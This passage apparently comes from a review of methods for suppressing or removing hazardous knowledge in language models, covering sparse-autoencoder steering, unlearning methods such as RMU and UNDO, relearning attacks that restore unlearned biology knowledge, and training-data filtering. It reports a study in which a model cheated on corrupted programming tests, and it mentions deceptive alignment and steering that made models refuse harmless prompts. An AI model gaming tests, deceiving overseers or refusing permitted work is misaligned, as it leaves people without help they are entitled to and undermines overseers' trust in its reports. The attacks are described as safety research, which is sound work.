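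Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each a is a number for how active that feature is on the current text. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, but training forces nearly all the a's to zero on any given text. Researchers hope that each active feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or an apology, and they check this by reading the passages that activate it most.

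To change a feature, the operator replaces its activity a with a chosen value c, which amounts to

h′ = h + (c − a) d

This is activation steering again, with d as the vector and a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. The dictionary is never complete, and *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that changing the autoencoder's features cannot affect the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

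*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early test of using the method to strengthen refusals. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues looked at which features were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They picked the feature that raised refusals most reliably and held it at a high value throughout each run. MMLU, in the table, is a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

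| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| With a written safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

At the higher setting, the model refused nearly all dangerous prompts and two thirds of harmless ones, and it lost most of its skill at mathematics. It never refused a question on the ability tests, so over-refusal doesn't explain that loss. The feature seems to have been tied to general competence, or else holding it at such a high value disrupted the model too much.

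The same tool can suppress knowledge. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tried this on biology features in Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and measured the effect with WMDP. Setting the features to zero did very little. The researchers had to make them negative, and doing this to several at once did at least as much damage elsewhere as a standard unlearning method. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) got better results by changing the features only when a classifier flagged the input.

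### The French feature in Gemma 3

None of these results settles whether a model can still use its knowledge while an operator suppresses a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined this question using languages. Languages suit the purpose because researchers can test knowledge of them in several ways, such as asking a model to write French, understand it, or translate. Researchers can also find a French feature fairly easily by running the same sentences through the model in many languages and looking for a feature that is active only on the French ones.

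The study suppressed features of this kind in Gemma 3 and measured how well the model could produce, comprehend and translate the corresponding language. Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from producing French, but it still understood French, and its general reasoning, as measured by MMLU, was intact. The study concludes that understanding a language and being inclined to write it depend on separate mechanisms, and that changing a feature biases the model's output but leaves its knowledge unchanged.

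French remained usable inside the model while the researchers were steering it to suppress the language. This is more informative than the return of French once the steering stopped, which was bound to happen. A tester who asked for a paragraph in French would have concluded that the model had lost the language, but asking questions in English about a French text would have shown that the model still understood it. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, a model that no longer writes about virology might still be able to tell a user which of two experimental plans is more likely to work.

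That "if" matters because a language is an unusual kind of capability. A model has to select a language for every reply, so it isn't surprising that one feature can act as a switch. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) had already changed the output language of earlier Gemma models by altering one feature, with up to 90% success across Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French. Virology has no obvious switch like this, and steering with the biology features in the 2024 experiment worked much less well. French also shares a lot with English and Spanish, so the model may have understood it partly through its knowledge of those languages.

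Models from other families may be organised differently too. The study raises the possibility that fine-tuning is just as shallow, but an experiment that changes activations can't settle this, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

### Tendencies that are not a body of knowledge

Steering is easy to undo, which is often an advantage for a developer who runs the model on its own servers. If steering towards refusal also blocks help with chemistry homework, the developer can lower the steering strength α the same day, or set it differently for a verified laboratory.

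Steering can also address problems that deletion can't, such as deception. No set of documents contains a model's tendency to deceive, and a model that knew nothing about lying would be bad at spotting fraud or following the plot of a novel. Ordinary safety training may not be enough either. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that training and testing based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.

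The best recent evidence concerns a related tendency, reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how work is scored instead of doing the work. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of them. The team compared the model's activations when it was planning to cheat with those when it decided against it, and limited how far the activations could go in the cheating direction. Cheating fell to 3% or less, with no significant change in how many uncorrupted problems the model solved. A vector found by optimisation eliminated cheating in the test, while the share of ordinary problems solved rose from 75% to 82%.

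A written instruction not to cheat did almost as well, at 2%, and takes even fewer resources. Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less effective in long tasks, where earlier text drops out of the model's context window and other agents may give conflicting instructions. That is plausible, but the comparison on these problems gives little reason to prefer steering.

They also tested whether the cheating direction was related to dishonesty in general by having the model write short stories in which a character has something to lose by answering a question truthfully. Steering towards cheating made the characters lie more, and steering away from it made them lie less. The second effect was smaller, possibly because the characters didn't lie very often to begin with.

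## Unlearning after training, and why it usually suppresses

Unlike filters, refusal training and steering, unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. This would be very attractive if it worked, because a little further training costs almost nothing compared with training a new model. Most unlearning methods make a model fail virology tests, but researchers have repeatedly recovered the knowledge, sometimes with as few as five examples.

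### Scrambled activations and flattened outputs

The best-known method is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published it together with the WMDP test. The developer chooses one layer of the model and collects a forget set, such as papers on dangerous viruses, and a retain set, such as Wikipedia articles. Training then minimises the sum of two terms:

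L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h gives the chosen layer's activations in the model being trained, and h₀ gives the same layer's activations in a frozen copy of the original model. The text x_f comes from the forget set, and x_r comes from the retain set. The developer draws u, a random vector scaled to length 1, at the start and keeps it fixed. The number c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how much weight the retain set gets.

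The first term pulls the activations on every virology text towards the same meaningless point, c·u. After enough training, questions about bird flu and smallpox produce nearly the same activations, so the later layers have little information with which to answer either. The second term penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU in this form. An early version of Li and colleagues' paper instead used a direction computed from pairs of prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". This method cut the WMDP biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The damage was concentrated in subjects close to the target. The model kept its college biology but also lost much of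 its introductory virology.

Early robustness tests were also encouraging. Linear probes trained on the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated jailbreak search broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version.

Entropy-maximising unlearning, or MaxEnt, works on the model's outputs instead of a middle layer. It trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on forget text, and trains it as usual on retain text. When Lee and colleagues used it to make a small model unlearn Korean, the loss on Korean text rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. A model that spread its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, about the size of the one they used, would have a loss of 12.45. An older method, gradient difference,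 maximises the loss on forget text. It raised the Korean loss above 30, which means the model confidently predicted wrong tokens instead of spreading its guesses evenly.

### How the early methods failed

Later in 2024, Łucki, Wei and colleagues attacked a published RMU version of Zephyr-7B in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. For comparison, they also trained the original model to refuse questions on the WMDP subjects. The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions, where the original model got 64.4%.

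| Attack | Unlearned with RMU | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the best intermediate layer | 31.8% | 48.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 texts from the retain set | 61.6% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 texts from the forget set | 62.4% | 57.3% |
| Removing chosen directions from the activations | 64.7% | 50.7% |

The result from the ten retain-set texts is the most damaging for RMU, because the texts came from outside the hazardous material and could hardly have taught the model the answers. Removing directions required no change to the weights. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on the same prompts, averaged the differences at each layer, and removed the resulting direction while the model ran. RMU's shift in the activations was regular enough for an attacker to reverse.

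RMU beat refusal training in only one of these tests, where the RMU model's answers were much harder to read from its intermediate layers. However, Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for companies that keep their weights private, and the attacks in the table require access to the weights.

When a relearning attack restores facts, the attacker may simply have taught them to the model again. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test to rule this out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They collected facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. If retraining also restored the 157, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

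Retraining recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on facts learned in the initial training. This held for every method tested, including RMU and gradient difference, when unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on material it was meant to keep by no more than 5%. The percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone would score about 25% on a four-choice test. If the original model scored 65%, an 88% recovery would mean a score of about 57%, which is still four fifths of the original margin over guessing.

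Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which means that the weights would give no hint of the answer even to someone who could inspect every one of them. Had the true year been 1949, the unlearned weights would not have been predictably different.

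### Two models with the same outputs

These failures could have been due only to crude methods. Unlearning usually aims to make a model behave like an oracle, a model that never trained on the unwanted material, and none of these methods imitated an oracle perfectly. Lee and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if a method did.

In their main experiment the unwanted capability was Korean. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and an oracle of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle on both English and Korean text. At each position, the copying loss compares the oracle's probabilities P for the next token with the student's probabilities Q:

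D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all tokens x and equals zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Lee and colleagues also gave the same training to a network with random weights. The loss fell close to zero for both students. After training, each student predicted the next word of a Korean sentence about as badly as the oracle, and in the same way.

The team then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They repeated the attack at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and checked progress every five steps. At every learning rate, the student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the fresh student learned it slowly, at about the same pace as the oracle.

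A second version of the experiment used arithmetic and a model with 300 million parameters. The original model could add, subtract, multiply and divide, while the oracle had learned only addition and subtraction. The original model was trained to copy the oracle, and then all three models were trained on about 2 million tokens that included multiplication and division. As in the first version, the original model learned the missing operations much faster than the other two.

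Both students were trained on the same Korean text and copied the same teacher. They differed only in their starting weights, so the fast recovery must have come from something the bilingual model already contained and the copying didn't remove. This is strong evidence that training on outputs alone, however well it is done, suppresses a capability without removing it. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and Korean made up half of the original training data, a far larger share than virology would have in a real model's training data. If a capability was learned from less text, less of it might remain after unlearning.

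### Copying into a fresh network

The fresh student relearned slowly, which suggests that distillation, or training one model to copy another's outputs, could remove a capability. Developers already use distillation to make smaller models that cost less to run. If the teacher has unlearned virology, even superficially, its outputs contain very little virology for the student to copy, and the student never receives the teacher's weights, which may still hold the knowledge.

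Lee and colleagues tested whether this works with an imperfect teacher, since a developer who already had an oracle wouldn't need to unlearn anything. They applied gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU to the original model, then distilled the result into a randomly initialized network of the same size. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and its student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student.

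*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a post by one of the paper's contributors, connects this to research on "subliminal learning". In that research, a student model picked up a teacher's hidden traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only when both had started from the same weights. A randomly initialized student doesn't share its teacher's starting weights, so it shouldn't pick up hidden traits this way. The post offers this as a complementary explanation of why distillation works, and the relearning curves don't depend on it.

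The method needs far less labelling than filtering, because the developer only has to identify examples of the unwanted material amounting to less than 0.01% of the original training data, instead of sorting all of it. However, the student in these experiments took as many training steps as the original model had. For a developer who wasn't already planning to distil the model, that removes most of unlearning's advantage over retraining.

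### Partly damaging the weights

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a random network. They call the procedure UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N is a set of random weights, the student starts from

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

The number α sets the amount of damage and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The student then learns to imitate the undamaged teacher until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the original training data once.

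Robustness here is the share of the gap between plain unlearning and data filtering that UNDO closed after a relearning attack. In the language experiment, more damage brought more robustness and needed more computation, in a roughly straight line. Even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In the arithmetic experiment, the gains were useful only from about α = 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation.

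The results on a real model were much less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but had the budget to copy it using only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of that amount. With α = 0.25, the model resisted relearning WMDP material better than before, but its MMLU score fell by about five points on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. With α = 0.6, the setting that had worked well on the small models, MMLU dropped from 55% to 25%, which is no better than guessing. The small models had needed 20% to 35% of their original training data to recover from that much damage. For Gemma, that would be at least 400 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the team used. A large company could pay for this, but it would be expensive.

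### The argument that cheap removal is impossible

*Bitter Lessons* draws a broad conclusion from this work about how training stores capabilities. Training finds weights that help with prediction, and the same weights end up supporting many behaviours, so a capability isn't stored in a separate part of the network. To remove one, a developer has to rebuild the structure that supported it, and the compute this takes depends on how much structure has to change. A method that barely alters the weights leaves that structure intact, and an attacker can reconnect it with a little fine-tuning. On this view, the search for a robust algorithm that takes little compute is probably misguided, because the goal may be incoherent.

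The post says there is no formal argument that this must be true, and it makes an exception for future models that are sparse and fully interpretable. It also accepts that suppression may be enough when the threat is less serious.

The experiments rule out methods that train only on outputs, because matching an oracle's outputs failed even when the match was nearly perfect. They don't rule out a method that changes the right internal representations. The amount of repair UNDO needs is also not a general lower limit, because UNDO damages every weight, including the great majority that have little to do with the target. More precise damage might need much less repair.

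The argument also allows exceptions. If the difficulty of removal depends on how much structure has to change, Korean should be hard to remove from a model when half its training was on Korean, but a hundred facts about viruses could be quite easy to remove. Narrow knowledge is therefore the natural place to look for a counterexample.

### Making the capability harder to learn

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, a paper from September 2026, instead proposes a way to block the attacker's fine-tuning. Fine-tuning uses gradients to set the direction and size of the change to each weight. In many current models, each MLP contains a gate that applies a function φ to an incoming number u, and the gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to the slope φ′(u). When u is far below zero, the slope is close to zero, so the attacker's data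 hardly changes those weights.

The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on hazardous text to find out which gates respond most, then throws the copy away. Training restarts from the original weights with an extra penalty on each of those gates:

ReLU(u − τ)²

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the penalty applies only while u is above a negative threshold τ. Two further terms suppress hazardous answers and preserve ordinary performance, as in other unlearning methods.

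The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning the treated model on hazardous biology papers that the defender hadn't used. After 125 updates it scored 34.13% on WMDP biology, compared with 65.36% for the untreated model. RMU scored almost the same as the treated model, at 34.83%. The difference of 0.7 points is about nine questions out of 1,273, well within chance.

RMU's good score is also a reason to doubt the attack. Łucki and colleagues had brought an RMU version of the same model back to 62.4% with five texts, so a test that RMU passes can't distinguish removal from suppression. The two RMU models were not identical, but the most likely explanation for most of the gap is that the new attack was too weak. It lasted 150 updates, or at most about 1.2 million tokens, with one low learning rate and one random seed.

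Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop models from learning facts about invented authors, and scored each model by how much of the end of an answer it could predict correctly. After five rounds of fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B scored 92.85% with the defence and 90.92% without it, so the defence gave no protection at that point. The defence gave a modest advantage on the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, but ten rounds of fine-tuning undid about 70% of the reduction in the gates' average slope.

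Even a stronger result would be hard to interpret as removal. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning speed is a poor test of removal for methods designed to slow fine-tuning, since the knowledge may still be in the model. An attacker may also find a way around the slowdown. Lee and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on WMDP knowledge partly for this reason. One defence, representation noising, resisted other attacks better but was much easier to break when the researchers shrank the weights slightly before fine-tuning.

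### Removing only what is specific to a fact

The best candidate for a counterexample is the method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025), which starts from a diagnosis of why unlearning fails. Sondej and Yang computed the change to a small model's weights that would make it less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The same change weakened "Madrid" as the capital of Spain 84% as much as it weakened "Paris". Most of the change was to representations that the two facts share, such as the idea of a capital city.

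An attacker can repair shared representations with any text that uses them. That would explain why ten harmless texts restored biology knowledge in an RMU model, and why retraining on some facts brought back others. Sondej and Yang tested this idea in 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. They divided each run at the point where the loss on retain data had risen by 0.1%. Forgetting from before that point generally survived the attack, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They chose 0.1% by trial and error, so the exact figure may not carry over to other models.

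Their method tries to leave shared representations alone. In an MLP layer, the update to the weights is the product of the incoming activations and the gradients at the layer's output. Sondej and Yang use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to identify what the activations on many texts have in common. They first subtract the part of each activation vector a that lies along the average direction, then remove the leading components p₁ to pₖ:

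a_pure = a − Σ (a · pᵢ) pᵢ

They remove 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, then compute the update from what is left. In the France example, the remainder would ideally be specific to Paris. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supports this approach with a separate analysis. It finds that existing methods mostly change the dominant components of a model's representations, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes along minor components last better.

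Sondej and Yang tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with facts behind 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They compared it with circuit breakers, which trains a model's activations on harmful text away from their original direction. They stopped their own method once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They allowed circuit breakers a 3% rise, because under the stricter limit no rival method lowered accuracy by more than one point. After the relearning attack, their method had reduced biology accuracy over 30 times as much as circuit breakers had.

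That ratio is unstable because it divides by a very small number. The workshop abstract of *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives 30 times for biology and 6 for cybersecurity, while the full paper gives 80 and 30. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches the level of guessing, so a factor of 80 implies that circuit breakers produced a lasting loss of less than one point. Two results are more useful: accuracy on the biology facts stayed close to guessing after the attack, and the method took less than three seconds of computing per fact on one processor.

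The attack was fairly demanding in that it ran for 100 passes over the attacker's data, and Sondej and Yang counted the highest accuracy reached after smoothing out noise. But they followed Deeb and Roger in giving the attacker only other facts from the same subject. This is a good test of whether the tested facts were still hidden in the weights. It doesn't show how fast the model would relearn them from a paper that states them, or whether an oracle would learn them any more slowly.

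For a hundred or so separate facts, robust unlearning that takes little computing time looks possible, and the strong form of the *Bitter Lessons* argument is probably wrong. Virology as a whole is a harder case. At the measured speed, unlearning a million facts would take one processor about 26 days, so computing time wouldn't be the obstacle. But nobody has shown that the damage to other abilities would stay near 0.1% with that many facts. Somebody would also have to write the facts down. Sondej and Yang note that existing collections of hazardous text consist mostly of harmless sentences, that better ones would take experts a great deal of work, and that publishing them would be dangerous.

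Unlearning may also miss the same fact in another language. In the small model, the change that weakened "Paris" in English carried over at 54% strength to German, 16% to Russian and 4% to Portuguese. The method is also designed to preserve whatever is common across biology texts, including general knowledge that an attacker could use to work out some of the missing facts.

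## Filtering the training data so the capability is never learned

A developer who leaves virology out of the training text avoids the main problem with unlearning, which is finding the knowledge in the model's weights. But the developer must then make difficult decisions before training starts about which of hundreds of millions of documents would teach the capability. Mistakes are expensive to correct once the model is finished.

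### The model that never saw the data

Researchers judge removal by comparing the model with an oracle, a model trained without the data, because no test score can show on its own that the knowledge is gone. A developer can lower a WMDP score to the level of random guessing by keeping the knowledge in the model from reaching its answers, or by damaging the model's general knowledge of biology.

For the deletion of particular documents, this standard has a formal version. Two training runs on the same data end with slightly different weights, because the starting weights and the order of the text are random, so the definition compares probabilities. An unlearning method passes if, for every set R of possible weights,

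Pr[retrained weights in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned weights in R] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. The smaller ε and δ are, the harder it is to tell the two models apart. Retraining from scratch without the documents meets the standard with both at zero, which makes the removal exact.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes a way to do exact removal with less computation. The developer splits the training set into separate groups, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on its group. Accuracy can suffer when each group is small. Removing a whole subject such as virology would probably require retraining every model, since every group would contain papers on it.

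Even exact removal gives a guarantee only about the influence of the deleted documents. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this goal "untraining" and measure what a model owes to a single example x by its memorisation score:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, trained with x] − Pr[correct on x, trained without x]

Suppose a model reproduces a result from one virology paper 90% of the time, and would do so 88% of the time without that paper because other papers report the same result. Retraining the model from scratch without the paper would lower the rate by two percentage points. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model retrained without the deleted data kept its behaviour because near-duplicates remained in the training set.

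To remove the capability, the developer would have to leave out every document that teaches it. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that listing all these documents may be impossible in practice, and that for very general capabilities, such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of documents to list. Developers use data filters to try to identify the documents automatically.

### A filter for 400 million web pages

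*Deep Ignorance*, which O'Brien and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter starts with a list of 6,178 terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. About 92% of web pages contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training set without further checks. The rest can go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that identifies flagged pages that are harmless. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

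The team trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens in two phases. The second phase, the last 50 billion tokens, used higher-quality text with a large share of scientific papers. The "strong" filter removed every document the word list flagged, or 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it used the classifier to review flagged documents and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents.

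A model can answer some WMDP questions correctly without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each answer.

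| Training data | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, answers scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the second format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, but with the options shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may come from knowledge of general biology and skill at multiple-choice tests, which an oracle would also have. The unfiltered model didn't know much virology, so the experiment can't show how much filtering would weaken a model that would otherwise be very good at it.

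### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the collection of papers behind the WMDP questions, a much longer relearning attack than those in earlier work. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breakers, a post-training safeguard that Sondej and Yang also used as a comparison. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with circuit breakers.

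Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers, much as ten harmless texts had undone RMU, but it didn't change the filtered models' WMDP scores. This is good evidence of removal, because harmless text can restore access to dangerous knowledge only if the model already has it. The filtered models did worse in only one kind of test, where the attacker altered the activations directly and the model could see all four answer options.

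The team also added false biology documents to the training text to see if this worked better than filtering alone. It gave no clear benefit and often raised the WMDP scores, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the vocabulary of the questions.

The attack was still small in absolute terms. It used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, so at the same speed it would take about nine hours on one of the team's 128 training processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect the main limit to be good data, and note that the WMDP datasets and test cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public database, so someone who knew which ones to choose could collect them for much less. Truly dangerous instructions are presumably harder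 to find than these papers, which stood in for them.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that judges whole documents must keep or discard all of a gardening article that has one paragraph on *E. coli*. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology, the most closely related field. Only about 23% of the documents in their training set contained no medical tokens, and in the documents that a document-level classifier flagged, only half the tokens were medical. Models can also learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages.

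To label tokens, the researchers selected about 600 features related to medicine from a sparse autoencoder for one of Google's Gemma models. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word. Running this procedure on the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier processes the text in both directions, which helps it distinguish a computer virus from a biological one.

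They then tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

The main measure is a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain loss on medical text. The researchers work out how much computation C₀ an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, and divide:

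slowdown = C / C₀

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. That means the token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Computation in these experiments grows roughly with the square of model size, so a slowdown of 30 corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 to one of about 22 million.

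The second figure, 7,000, is less certain than the first. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend beyond the trained models. Still, filtering clearly became more effective as the models grew, and token filtering beat document filtering at every size.

The models' written answers show the same difference. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly mentioned contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but confused the toxin with other toxins. The model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

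### Relearning medicine

The slowdown doesn't measure how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore the capability, since fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned English and a good deal of science. Rathi and Radford measured this separately by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal required 13 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking three times as many, and document filtering 1.5 times as many.

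That last figure is hard to reconcile with the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents. The experiments differ in almost everything else, including the subject, the model size, the safeguard that filtering was compared with, and the measure of recovery. Medicine is also a far broader subject than hazardous virology, and many documents that a document filter would keep mention it in passing. A developer shouldn't assume that any particular filter will give a tenfold advantage.

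Larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover the capability, relative to their original training, whichever safeguard they had. RMU weakened faster than filtering as models grew, so the gap between them widened. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous capability from the few examples the filter misses.

### Can a model refuse what it doesn't understand?

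A filtered model still has to respond sensibly to a question about nerve agents, and it may be able to learn to refuse such questions even with little knowledge of the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. After this training, the token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The loss-masking model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

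They suggest that the token-removal model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easy. The drawback is that the model has trouble telling unfamiliar subjects apart. In a related test, the token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to set different rules for two subjects that the filter had removed.

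Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to attack with prompts. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. That seems plausible, since an insult can be made entirely of ordinary words. Filtering also cannot prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt.

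### What the filter takes and what it misses

Two numbers describe the quality of a filter:

recall = hazardous documents removed / all hazardous documents

precision = hazardous documents removed / all documents removed

The word list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set that included web pages (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). In the real training data, an even larger share of the flagged documents was probably harmless. When the classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only those it rated more likely hazardous than not, the share of documents removed in the first phase fell from 8.42% to 0.94%. If the classifier was roughly right, about nine in ten of the documents that the word list removed were harmless.

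The weak filter was also very cautious. It dropped any flagged document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being hazardous, including a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19 and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. Scores on general tests hardly fell, perhaps because the team replaced the removed documents with other text. That would be harder for a developer who is running short of good text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which studies filtering for quality rather than for hazards, finds that with enough computation it can be best not to filter at all.

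Material the filter misses is the more serious problem for safety. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They suggest filtering aggressively and training a larger model, which can still learn biology from the remaining text. This gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping biology, but it also lowered performance across the board. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

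A classifier that does well on a test set can still make a poor filter. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared several classifiers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on artificial test documents. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers added it as a second check after a smaller classifier. The resulting filter slightly raised the model's WMDP score instead of lowering it, possibly because real documents differ from the artificial ones.

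The small classifier worked better alone, cutting the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8% with no significant loss on the harmless tests. That removes a third of the model's margin over random guessing. Stricter thresholds damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology first. Rathi and Radford likewise found a slight loss in biology after token filtering. For a developer who wants a model to help design vaccines, this loss is probably the most important drawback. Better labels can reduce it only where the useful and the dangerous knowledge are in different passages.

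### One set of capabilities for each training run

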